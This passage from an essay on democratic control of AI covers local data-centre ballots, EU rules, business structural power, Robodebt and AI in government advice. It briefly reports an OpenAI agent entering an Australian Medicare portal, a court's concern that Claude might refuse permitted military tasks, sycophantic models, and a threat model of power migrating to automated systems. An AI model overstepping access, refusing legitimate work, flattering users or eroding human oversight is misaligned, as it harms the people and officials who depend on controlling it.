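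The democratic argument supports passing a strong federal law, but it gives little reason to stop states from acting first. If Congress replaces Illinois's audit rule with a federal one, voters in all fifty states have had a say. If it overrides the Illinois rule without replacing it, people in Illinois lose some influence and people in Ohio gain none. A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid that loss, but companies would still face different rules in stricter states, and courts would have to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one.

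### Local votes on data centres

Federal preemption proposals have mostly left control of data centres to states and local authorities. Trump's order called for a law from Congress that would not override state rules on data centres, except through general permitting reforms. The March proposal let local authorities decide where data centres are built, as the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) explains.

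Towns and counties have used their authority over land use. Councils can refuse to rezone farmland for industry, or they can adopt a moratorium, which stops new approvals for a fixed time. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts of the measures go as high as 46, probably because people disagree about which ones to include.

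The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people. Its voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before the town approves large industrial projects, as Engadget reported in *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

Many of the successful measures were milder than the bans some news reports described. A common type, especially in the Midwest, limits a data centre's electricity demand, typically to 25 megawatts. Others last only for a set period, such as 180 days. Some were outright bans, including those that Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, passed with 76% and 77% of the vote. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

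These votes avoid most of the steps at which public influence can fail, because residents decide the rule themselves. It does not matter whether a representative fears a donor or understands the subject. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens, rather than officials, began more than half of the measures. It also cites a claim by the campaign group Data Center Resistance that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has a reason to exaggerate, but if the ratio is even roughly right, heavy spending failed to offset the votes, which is the opposite of what Acemoglu and Robinson's invariance result predicts.

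### What local votes cannot stop

A town can keep a data centre off its land, but the developer can build in the next county. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that communities had enacted more than 300 local bans, yet only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, had been delayed. The industry expected to bring 38 gigawatts into operation by 2027. If these figures are right, the bans had delayed capacity equal to about 6% of that amount.

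The real effect could be larger, because a count of delayed projects leaves out those that companies never proposed, or smaller, because some towns with bans might never have attracted a data centre. Companies seem to be adapting. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for small projects of 20 to 30 megawatts, and links this to local opposition and delays at their largest sites. Some of these small projects would fit under a 25-megawatt limit.

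State law often protects projects that already have approval, so a vote may come too late to stop them. New limits can even make a town's existing data centres more profitable, because their owners will face less competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

Residents also need to know about a project in time to influence it. Companies looking for a site often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements, because landowners raise their prices when they learn that a large technology company wants to buy. But the agreements can keep residents from finding out who is coming, or how much water and power the project will use, until officials have negotiated most of the terms. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court in 2021 to stop a newspaper from getting Google's water records. When the city released them a year later, they showed that Google's data centres used more than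 a quarter of the city's water.

A state can restrict connections to the electricity grid, which developers find harder to avoid. In Texas, the state's pause on grid approvals can keep a data centre from opening even if the developer has land and a building permit, unless the centre has its own power supply. The governor appoints the commissioners who oversee the Texas grid, so voters have some indirect influence over it. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, has called for an immediate moratorium on data centres, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

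Grid officials may pause approvals because they fear blackouts, whatever voters think, so a pause is better evidence of the state's authority than of public influence.

Control over buildings gives voters little control over what happens inside them. A council can limit noise, water use and electricity demand, but it cannot decide how a company tests the model it trains there. Local opposition could slow AI development if it spread to enough places, but most local measures concern the effects on neighbours.

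### Voters outside the United States

Most people who use American AI models cannot vote in American elections, but their governments can set conditions for selling the models in their countries. The European Union (EU) has gone furthest in using this power.

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold in Europe, wherever the developer is based. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, take the model off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

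The EU has been slower to regulate how organisations use AI. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Europeans therefore have stronger legal protection against a catastrophic failure at an AI developer than against an employer's unfair hiring system. By contrast, the American draft of June 2026 would have let states keep their power over how AI is used but removed their power over how it is developed.

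European voters influence this only indirectly, through national governments and the European Parliament. Companies can also avoid EU rules by withholding a product. In 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU a new model that could handle both images and text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Withholding a product costs the company European revenue, so the threat is less credible when the product earns a great deal there. The Commission's enforcement powers are too new for anyone to know how much they will change developers' conduct.

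Controlling sales is less useful to a country when an AI agent can cause trouble there over the internet. Australia opened an inquiry after an OpenAI agent entered a portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. An inquiry can find out what happened and recommend new rules. But Australians do not elect the legislators in Washington or Sacramento who could regulate OpenAI's training directly, and Australian inspectors cannot inspect its San Francisco offices on their own authority.

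Australia's weak position is partly its own choice. In December 2025 its government decided to rely mainly on existing laws instead of introducing mandatory rules for high-risk AI. The same month it began to enforce a ban on social media accounts for children under 16, and foreign companies removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within weeks. Some children will have found ways around the ban, but the response shows that a country of about 28 million people can change how American companies treat its residents' accounts. Making OpenAI train its agents differently would be harder, because OpenAI trains them outside Australia and the same models serve the whole world.

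### Trade agreements and access to source code

Governments can also give up some of their authority by treaty. Several trade agreements stop a government from requiring a software company to hand over its source code, the instructions that programmers write, before it can sell the software in that country. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 also protects the algorithms expressed in the code.

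These clauses have a legitimate purpose, since without them a government could demand a company's source code and pass it to a local competitor. They also contain exceptions. Under the North American agreement, a regulator or court can require a company to hand over code for a specific investigation. The clause would probably stop Canada from inspecting the code of every American hiring system before it went on sale, but a regulator could demand one system's code if an applicant complained that it had discriminated against her. The clause therefore makes it harder for governments to prevent harm through routine inspection, though they can still investigate afterwards.

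Such clauses probably matter more for conventional software than for frontier models. Nobody can learn what a large model will do just by reading its code, because its behaviour depends mostly on numbers set during training. It is unclear whether these numbers count as source code or as an algorithm under the agreements. Regulators can still test a model from the outside and ask for the developer's own test results.

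The clauses do not bind every country that deals with American companies. Australia's main trade agreement with the United States, which dates from 2005, has no clause on source code, so it would not stop the Medicare inquiry from asking to see OpenAI's source code. Where a clause does apply, it also binds later governments. If voters elect a party that promises routine inspections, the new government must renegotiate the agreement, leave it or risk trade penalties to carry them out.

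### Which levels still change what companies do

By December 2026, the strongest evidence that voters had changed companies' conduct came from local governments, but local decisions mostly affected where companies built and how large their sites were. States had more influence over safety practices. California's law already applied to frontier developers, and New York's was about to. But both laws let developers write much of their own safety plans, and federal preemption could prevent states from demanding more.

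The EU can make stronger demands than any American state because it can remove a model from a market of about 450 million people. This makes it the best current test of whether voters can govern companies based abroad. If the Commission orders a developer to change a model and the developer makes the change worldwide, European voters will have more effective power over AI than Americans get from Congress. If developers instead release a separate version for Europe, European voters will influence only that version.

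Congress could do more than any of these governments, since most frontier developers are American and cannot easily move their staff and data centres abroad. It clearly has the authority to pass a general AI law, so its failure to do so must come from a lack of will, agreement or understanding.

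## Why elected governments may not use the power they have

A legislature can have clear authority to regulate an industry, and many members who want to, but still decide against it for fear that companies will invest elsewhere. Political scientists call this influence the structural power of business. Companies have it even when they do not lobby or fund campaigns, because governments need their investment. A researcher who looked only at donations and meetings would therefore miss it.

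### Lindblom's market prison

The best-known account is "The Market as Prison" (1982), by the political scientist Charles Lindblom. He noted that a government in a market economy cannot order companies to invest, hire or cut prices, so it has to offer them conditions they find worthwhile. If it doubled the minimum wage overnight, some employers would close, others would stop hiring, and voters would blame the government for the unemployment. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) explains that many reforms trigger this kind of punishment automatically. Parties therefore avoid proposing them.

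Businesses can put pressure on a government without any company intending to punish it. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, trace this pressure to separate investment decisions by thousands of firms, each looking after its own profits. They contrast it with instrumental power, which companies get from lobbying, donations and supporters in government.

Elections are part of how structural power works, because officials fear unemployment mostly for how voters who lose their jobs will react. A government that drops a popular rule to protect jobs may therefore be giving voters what they want most. But how many jobs would be lost under the rule depends on what owners decide to do and how easily the law lets them leave, and a different law could reduce the losses.

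Critics of Lindblom replied that market economies have very different taxes, welfare systems and regulations, so governments still have a wide choice of policies. Hacker and Pierson accept this and argue that structural power, the influence companies have because governments fear losing investment, varies. It is weak when a company's assets are hard to move, and strong in federal systems, because a company can move to another state more easily than to another country. The fear of losing investment can also rule out some policies but leave officials several others to choose from, so companies still need lobbyists to influence the details.

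Companies usually know better than officials whether they would leave, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the risk. *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy* describes how firms can use a fall in investment to bargain, even when market forces caused most of it, as in the crash of 2008. They promise to invest again in exchange for concessions. Once officials have seen this happen, they may make concessions in response to a threat alone.

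### Taxing owners without losing investment

In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) used a formal model and found that a government can divide income between workers and owners in almost any way it likes while companies keep investing. To do this, it has to tax only the profit that owners take out of a company, not the profit that the company reinvests. This is an important exception to Lindblom's argument, which seems to imply that a government cannot take much from owners without making everyone poorer.

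Suppose a company has made a profit of $100. It can pay the money to its owners now, or buy equipment that will bring in $110 after one year and pay them then. The owners will wait only if they earn at least 8% by doing so.

| Tax | Owners get now | Owners get in a year if the company reinvests | Return from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $110 | 10% |
| 40% of all profit | $60 | $63.60 | 6% |
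| 40% of profit paid out | $60 | $66 | 10% |
| None now, 40% of profit paid out from next year | $100 | $66 | −34% |

An ordinary profit tax stops the investment. The company has only $60 left to reinvest, and the government takes $2.40 of the $6 that this earns, so the owners would rather have their money now. A tax on payouts takes 40% whether the owners are paid this year or next, so waiting is as attractive as it was without any tax. The same would be true at 80%, with the owners choosing between $20 now and $22 next year.

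The last row shows how the government becomes dependent on investors again. If owners expect a new tax, they take their money out before it starts. Even a small expected increase can have this effect. If the tax on payouts is already 40% and owners expect it to rise to 45%, they can have $60 now or $60.50 in a year, a return of less than 1%. Investment recovers once the new rate is in force, because waiting no longer means facing a higher tax rate.

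This is a particular problem for democracies because a party that wants to tax owners normally has to campaign on it and a parliament has to debate it, which gives owners months or years of warning. Investment may fall before the election, and the party may lose votes as a result, even though the tax would do little harm once it was in place.

The example assumes that the owners can invest only at home. If they can move the $100 to a country that will never tax the payout, they will get $110 instead of $66. A government can prevent this by taxing its residents on income they earn anywhere, which is easier for the United States than for a single state.

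Congress can exempt reinvested profit from a tax, but it cannot exempt AI investment from a safety law meant to change how companies train their models. If outside testing made training less profitable, Congress could make up the difference with a subsidy, and voters would then be paying the companies to accept the rule.

### How much the American economy depends on AI investment

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and similar companies were on course to double their spending to about $800 billion in 2026, according to the consultancy Capital Economics, cited in CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular*. It expected them to spend $1 trillion in 2027. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that US investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026.

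AI investment has added less to US economic growth than one might expect from these sums. Capital Economics estimates that it added about 0.3 percentage points in 2025 and will add about the same in 2026. Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at 0.4 points. The economy was growing by about 2% a year, so AI investment accounted for roughly a seventh to a fifth of that growth.

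Barron's magazine calculated 37% for the first nine months of 2025, according to 余's *AI拉動效應放緩 第3季對美國GDP貢獻度創今年最低*. It counted all spending on computers, software and research, whether or not it was related to AI, and does not seem to have subtracted imports. When an American company buys a server from abroad, statisticians count the purchase as investment and then subtract it as an import, so it adds nothing to American output. Imports of AI equipment subtracted about 1.5 percentage points from growth in the third quarter of 2026, according to an estimate in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США*.

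A law that slowed AI investment a little would reduce economic growth by less than many politicians may fear. Capital Economics estimates that a 10% annual fall in AI spending would reduce growth by only about 0.1 percentage points. Other industries might also use some of the construction workers and computer chips that AI companies gave up. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* argues that the boom has taken both away from other kinds of investment.

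The stock market may worry politicians more. Richer Americans have spent more as their AI shares have risen, and Stephen Brown of Capital Economics estimates that this is adding about 0.5% to the economy in 2026. If share prices fell by 20%, he expects that gain to become a loss of about the same size. The total change of about one percentage point would be ten times the estimated effect of a 10% cut in AI spending, and a law could cause it merely by frightening investors.

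Investment may fall whatever the government does. Brown calculates that AI companies would need about $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s to justify spending at this level, which he thinks is very unlikely. But if Congress passed a strict law shortly before a slump, the companies could blame the law, and many voters might believe them. A cautious politician has a reason to avoid that risk even if she thinks the law would do no economic harm.

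### Tax breaks for data centres

States are more exposed to this pressure than Congress, because a company can build its data centre in another state. More than 35 states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax or offer something similar, as Hindustan Times' *States That Gave Data Centers Billions in Tax Breaks* reports. The tax is often 6% or 7% of the price, and companies replace the equipment every few years.

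A sales tax on servers is a tax on investment, so Przeworski and Wallerstein's result is of little help to states. In the example above, a 7% sales tax on equipment would cut the return from 10% to about 3%, although the effect would be smaller for equipment that lasted longer. A state would struggle to tax payouts instead, because most of the owners live elsewhere.

The exemptions became much more expensive when AI companies began building larger data centres. Ohio expected to lose $136 million in fiscal year 2026 but lost $1.6 billion, just over 5% of its tax revenue, according to TechRadar's *‘They seem to have more money than God’*. Virginia and Georgia each lost almost $2 billion. Texas is losing more than $1 billion a year, as Cobler and Mahajan report in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (2026).

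Many state politicians then changed their minds. Ohio's Republican governor, Mike DeWine, stopped taking new applications in May 2026, after the local press reported the cost and voters objected. New Jersey's senators unanimously approved a $500 million tax credit in 2024, but voted 35 to 4 in 2026 to cancel the remaining half. Legislators or governors in more than ten states have cut back the tax breaks or moved to do so. Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, wants to end his state's last exemption for new data centres but needs the legislature's approval, according to *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026).

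Companies could still threaten to move their projects, but voters now knew the cost and disliked the data centres. They also showed this by voting for local bans and limits. Structural power seems to depend on how much voters care about an issue, much as Culpepper found for lobbying. The change may not last. Ian Boccaccio, a tax adviser who works with data-centre companies, called the opposition "a passing fad" that would be over in two years.

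Earlier decisions also limit what voters can now do. Amazon, Meta and Google signed contracts with Ohio that secured their exemptions for decades, and a new legislature would have to renegotiate them.

Nobody yet knows how much investment the tax breaks brought in. Industry executives say companies will move future projects to states such as Indiana and Wyoming without them. Tristan Rader, a Democratic legislator in Ohio, thinks the companies can afford to build without the breaks. If Ohio's share of new projects stays the same now that it has stopped offering exemptions to newcomers, the state probably gave up much of that tax revenue for data centres it would have got anyway.

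### Rivalry with China

Competition with adversaries gives the US government another reason not to slow AI. In his executive order of December 2025, President Trump wrote that the country was in a race with them for supremacy in AI, and that American companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win it. The order remained the basis of federal policy on state AI laws in 2026. Trump has also given economic reasons, warning in September 2026 that places that refused data centres could expect "poverty, crime, and squalor".

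A government may oppose a strict AI law because it fears falling behind a rival, even if no companies would leave. Every American developer could stay, obey the law and remain profitable, but Chinese developers could catch up during the delays it caused. This worry is reasonable if AI gives a country a large military advantage and the delays would be long. It is a much weaker reason to oppose a safety audit that takes a few days.

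China's government could use the same argument. Both countries might then refuse a limit that each would accept if the other did too. Rivalry is therefore a reason to seek an agreement that each side can verify, as well as a reason not to act alone.

Governments have also responded to rivalry by controlling an industry more tightly. After the Second World War, Congress gave the government a monopoly on producing nuclear material, largely to keep the technology from other countries. In October 2022 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips to China, and the company lost sales as a result. Later rules were sometimes looser. Officials who cite China as a reason to leave AI companies alone are choosing one of several possible responses.

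### The Defense Department and Anthropic

A government may also hesitate to act against a company whose products it uses. In 2026, however, the US Defense Department clashed with one of its AI suppliers and showed that it could push back.

The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* explains. Anthropic objected to two of these, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After talks broke down in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would treat the company as a supply chain risk. This status lets the department remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work. Hegseth issued the formal decision four days later, on 3 March.

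Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company and found that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the military considered necessary and within the contract, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that the law did not cover a contractor that was open about its restrictions.

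Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, but Morse thought it would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

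The dispute shows that the government can give up a supplier when it has alternatives, but that doing so has drawbacks. Seventeen former national security officials told the court in October that the designation could leave the military without valuable technology as the United States competes with China. They pointed out that the Pentagon was still interested in Anthropic's Mythos model for its cyber capabilities.

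It is less clear that voters gained any influence. One argument for the department is that elected officials answer to voters for how the army uses AI, while Anthropic's managers do not. But many voters may share Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance, and they had no vote on whether the department should punish the company for it. The former officials also warned that developers would be less willing to build safeguards if they could lose the department's business over one it disliked.

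Four days after the appeals court's ruling, Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord with Anthropic and other AI companies. His administration had been willing to use legal force when a company restricted the military, so fear of upsetting a supplier cannot fully explain its gentler approach to safety. Part of the difference is legal. A customer can stop buying without a new law, while a general duty to test models would probably need one from Congress, though the president could have asked for it.

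### Governments that restrained important industries

Elected governments have imposed large costs on important industries many times, so the fear of losing investment does not always decide policy.

Hacker and Pierson studied how the United States came to have a national pension and unemployment system. Before the Great Depression, most welfare policy belonged to the states, whose leaders feared that expensive programmes would drive employers away. The Depression shifted the decision to the federal government, and employers could not escape a national law by moving to another state. Opponents of reform had to rely on lobbying at a time when the public was hostile to business, and in 1935 Congress passed the Social Security Act. Employers later softened some of its effects, but the main programmes survived.

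The Clean Air Act of 1970 is closer to AI regulation because it demanded a technical change. Congress told car manufacturers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90% within a few years, and the manufacturers said they did not know how. Congress later postponed the deadlines, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. The rule applied to every new car sold in the country, so manufacturers could not have avoided it by moving factories abroad. A law covering every AI model sold to Americans could work the same way.

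Norway taxes the profits of oil companies at 78% and lets them deduct much of their investment quickly. The companies have kept investing heavily there, which fits Przeworski and Wallerstein's result, but they also cannot move the oil. By late 2024 Britain's top rate on North Sea oil profits was also 78%, but the government had changed the tax several times in under three years, and companies blamed the uncertainty when they cut investment. The comparison is imperfect because Britain's fields are older and less productive.

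In these cases a national government acted, and the companies could not escape simply by moving. Congress is in a similar position with AI, although data centres tie companies to a country less firmly than oil fields do. A company can't move the building, but when it replaces the chips a few years later, it can put the new ones in another country.

These examples show that governments can overcome the fear of losing investment, but not how often that fear has led to the kind of nondecisions Bachrach and Baratz described.

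### Separating fear from agreement

A senator who votes against an AI law may fear losing investment, or may agree with the companies that the law is a bad idea. Her vote doesn't reveal which, and her speech might not either, since few politicians admit to giving in to a threat. Companies' public positions can also mislead. Hacker and Pierson point out that political actors often support what they think they can get rather than what they want, so a developer that backs a mild safety law may be trying to avoid a stricter one.

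The most useful evidence would come from comparing how legislators vote on the same rule when the risk of losing projects to other states is high and when it is low. Suppose Ohio's legislators vote on two bills. One ends the sales-tax exemption for data centres at once, and the other ends it only when 30 other states do the same. A legislator who fears losing projects to Indiana would oppose the first bill and support the second. One who believes the exemption is good policy would oppose both. Such votes could happen, since legislators in several states have already proposed agreements of this kind to limit subsidies for individual companies.

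Congress could hold a similar vote on a safety-testing bill that would take effect only if China adopted comparable rules and inspectors could confirm it. Members who oppose testing only because of the rivalry should support that bill.

Researchers could also look at rules that cost companies almost nothing, such as a duty to give a regulator the incident reports they already write. If officials resist those as well, fear of losing investment is a poor explanation, and agreement with the companies or a sense of obligation to donors becomes more likely. But officials may not know which rules are cheap. A legislator without an independent estimate of a rule's cost may accept the company's figure, and her vote would then not be based on a well-founded fear of losing investment or on considered agreement with the company.

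## Who understands the technology: voters, legislators and officials

If a legislator has to rely on a company's estimate of what a rule will cost, she has the authority to regulate the company but cannot judge whether she should. Similarly, voters can control a technology through elections only if they have some idea of what it does and who is responsible for it, because a vote can only reward or punish somebody.

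Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide which families get emergency housing, and the system wrongly turns one down. A software company built the model, a consultant chose the cut-off score, the housing office bought the system and the council approved the budget. The family may not even know that a model made the decision. Even if newspapers report the case, voters can't tell whether replacing the councillors would change anything.

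### What people learn at work

Adam Smith worried that workers who spent their lives on a few simple operations would become unable to judge their country's interests. *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) models this worry mathematically. In its example, a port needs customs specialists and terminal operators, and also coordinators who work out how inspections, ships and trains fit together. Specialists need less labour to do narrow tasks, so firms employ as few coordinators as they can. Each worker can hold only a fixed amount of knowledge and learns what the job requires.

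In the model, people judge policies with the knowledge they use at work. How well a voter understands an issue depends on the required field she knows least about:

understanding = (lowest ratio of knowledge held to knowledge needed) / (difficulty of combining that many fields)

A customs expert who knows nothing about rail transport therefore cannot judge a plan to expand the port, however much she knows about customs.

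Two candidates then compete by putting effort into designing good policies. Voters who understand less make larger random errors when they compare the candidates, so a candidate gains fewer extra votes by offering a better policy. Bonomi proves that both candidates make the same effort, which depends only on voters' average understanding. If nobody understood anything, the candidates would make no effort, although everyone could still vote.

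Employers pay for knowledge that increases output but not for its value to democracy. A worker has no reason to accept lower wages to gain knowledge that would help her as a voter either, since her vote almost never decides an election. Markets can therefore make people more specialised than is good for democracy, especially when policies involve many fields at once.

The effect of AI depends on whose work it replaces. In one of Bonomi's examples, production uses three equally important fields. Of the workers, 48% know one field, 36% know two and 16% know all three. The table extends this example to a policy that requires all three fields. In both AI cases, the technology saves 8% of all labour, and the displaced workers move into the remaining jobs.

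| | Know one field | Know two fields | Know all three | Average understanding (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 48% | 36% | 16% | 0.080 |
| AI replaces specialists' work | 43% | 39% | 17% | 0.087 |
| AI replaces the broadest coordinators' work | 52% | 39% | 9% | 0.043 |

Output rises by about 9% whether AI replaces the coordinators' work or the specialists' work, but replacing the coordinators' work cuts average understanding almost in half. Firms would automate coordination if AI saved slightly more labour there, and Bonomi shows that this could leave people worse off than automating the specialists' work.

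Survey evidence partly supports the link between work and understanding. Dutch workers answered questions on family policy slightly more accurately when the questions were closer to their occupation. In a European Central Bank survey, people who supervised a team or helped to set strategy knew more about inflation and the bank's role. Each duty was associated with a score about 2.6 percentage points higher, or 1.3 points higher when Bonomi compared the same person across years. These differences are small, and he does not claim that the duties caused them. The surveys also cannot show whether better-informed voters make candidates work harder. Nobody yet knows which kind of work AI will mostly replace.

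One response would be to give more authority to people who understand the issues. In the model, this helps when everyone wants the same thing from a policy. But when politicians can direct spending to particular groups, well-informed groups already attract more of it, and giving them extra authority can make the split more unequal. These groups may also keep useful analysis to themselves, even when sharing it would take no money or effort. AI developers have a similar conflict of interest, since they know the most about their models and have the most to lose from strict rules.

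### Voting and legislating without expert knowledge

Voters can sometimes make a sensible choice without much knowledge. When Californians voted on five competing insurance proposals in 1988, the political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed people as they left the polls. Those who knew few details, but knew which proposal the insurance industry supported, voted much like the best-informed voters.

In the same way, someone who knows nothing about how AI models work can judge a law by who supports it and what they stand to gain. This shortcut fails when voters cannot see those interests. In 2026, for example, AI donors paid for many super PAC advertisements that did not discuss AI. The shortcut also doesn't help voters judge a system that nobody has made into a political issue. Bonomi's model omits such shortcuts, so it probably exaggerates the harm from specialisation.

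Legislators can hire experts. The US Congress created its own advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972, but a new Republican majority stopped funding it in 1995. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a larger science and technology team that does some of the same work. Legislators' lack of technical understanding is therefore partly their own choice, and they can reverse it, though they may still ignore the advice they pay for.

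### The Chancellor Trap

Even well-informed politicians rely on reports and proposals that other people prepare. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that whoever filters the reports and drafts the proposals can govern in the ruler's name. The theory comes from imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide everything but could not read every document.

Niu's three historical cases each involve a different way of gaining control. Under the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court, called it a horse, and later prosecuted officials who had said it was a deer. After that, officials were afraid to contradict him. Under the Tang, eunuchs who carried urgent military messages came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. Under the Ming, secretaries attached a draft reply to each document. The emperor could write his own reply in red ink, but this took much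 more work than approving the draft, so he usually approved it.

Niu sees similar risks in government use of AI. Models that learn from human ratings tend to agree with the user. Search systems choose a few documents from thousands, and officials never see the rest. Language models write fluent drafts, but checking one properly means going back to the sources, which uses up the time the model saved. Officials can blame the system if they follow it and it turns out to be wrong, but they take the blame themselves if they wrongly overrule it.

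In these cases the ruler keeps formal power but loses effective power. In a democracy, voters lose influence too, because they can remove a minister but not the supplier or the permanent officials who prepared her options. The comparison with China is limited because Zhao Gao wanted power for himself. A search system has no such ambition, although the company that designs it may have its own interests.

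Niu also looked for evidence in ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. After a country improved its digital public services, a public database was less likely to list any AI failure there. A rise of 0.1 on an index of these services, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded failure. The estimate is imprecise and uses only 80 observations. Niu acknowledges that the estimate cannot show whether governments with better digital services hide failures or have fewer of them. The database also includes failures of private products, such as driverless cars, which better digital public services would have no obvious way of hiding.

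### Robodebt

One test of Niu's argument is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used an automated system from 2015 to 2019 to claim back welfare payments. The system compared tax records with the income people had reported to the welfare agency, often relying on a simple average, and did not use AI as people now understand it.

Suppose a student earned $13,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. The system could divide her income by 26 fortnights and treat her as having earned $500 in each one, including those when she earned nothing. It would then notify her that she owed money, and she would have to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

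The royal commission into Australia's Robodebt scheme found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the legal rules for calculating income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking regulator. The Daily Aus' *Crude and cruel* (2023) puts the unlawful debts at more than $1.7 billion. The government counts more than 500,000 victims, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

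Part of Niu's theory fits the case well. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 cases a year, but at its peak the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week. A debt stood unless the person disproved it, so the system's calculation usually became the decision, much as the Ming secretaries' drafts did.

Niu also claims that the algorithm kept Cabinet from learning what the policy was doing to people, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 omitted this advice. The inquiry's head, Catherine Holmes, accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the illegality, The Daily Aus reports. She also found that ministers had failed in their duties, according to SBS's *Robodebt Commissioner recommends civil and criminal charges* (2023). One was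 Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015, who in her view should have made sure that Cabinet understood the proposal and that it was lawful. Morrison rejected her findings.

It was people who kept the legal advice from Cabinet. Ministers also had plenty of warning about the harm. Newspapers began reporting false debts in December 2016, and the Ombudsman and a Senate committee investigated in 2017, but the government kept the scheme going.

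The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It examined the lawyers, appeals tribunal and watchdogs that might have stopped the scheme but, in its words, "did not or could not". Some tribunal members had ruled from 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt, but their rulings were private. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the department did not appeal.

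A court case ended the scheme. In 2019 a legal aid organisation helped Deanna Amato, who had received one of the false debts, to challenge it in the Federal Court. In September the government's chief legal adviser told it that the debts had no sound legal basis. In November the government stopped claiming debts based on averaged income alone and conceded Amato's case. It announced refunds in 2020, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised.

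Elections had less effect, and the government won the May 2019 election while the scheme was still running. The opposition then promised an inquiry, won office in 2022 and set up the inquiry that August, so voters helped to expose what had happened but did not stop it. A lack of understanding may not be the only reason they didn't, since Robodebt did not affect most voters and many may have approved of strict checks on people who claimed benefits.

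Niu's other main example, from the Netherlands, also shows that voters may not punish a failure they know about. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring system that helped officials wrongly accuse parents of childcare benefit fraud. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first again in the election two months later.

### Whether power is moving to automated systems

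Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, predicts a much greater loss of influence in a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In that future, people keep their voting rights, but "actual power has migrated to optimization processes", automated systems that allocate money and attention to meet some target.

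On this account, AI systems direct attention to visible crises, and governments move money and staff away from preventing slower problems. Officials come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more decisions to AI. They then lose the skills they need to challenge it.

Sahoo represents this with an equation for an institution's ability to question AI recommendations:

ability next year = ability this year × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if the ability goes unused)

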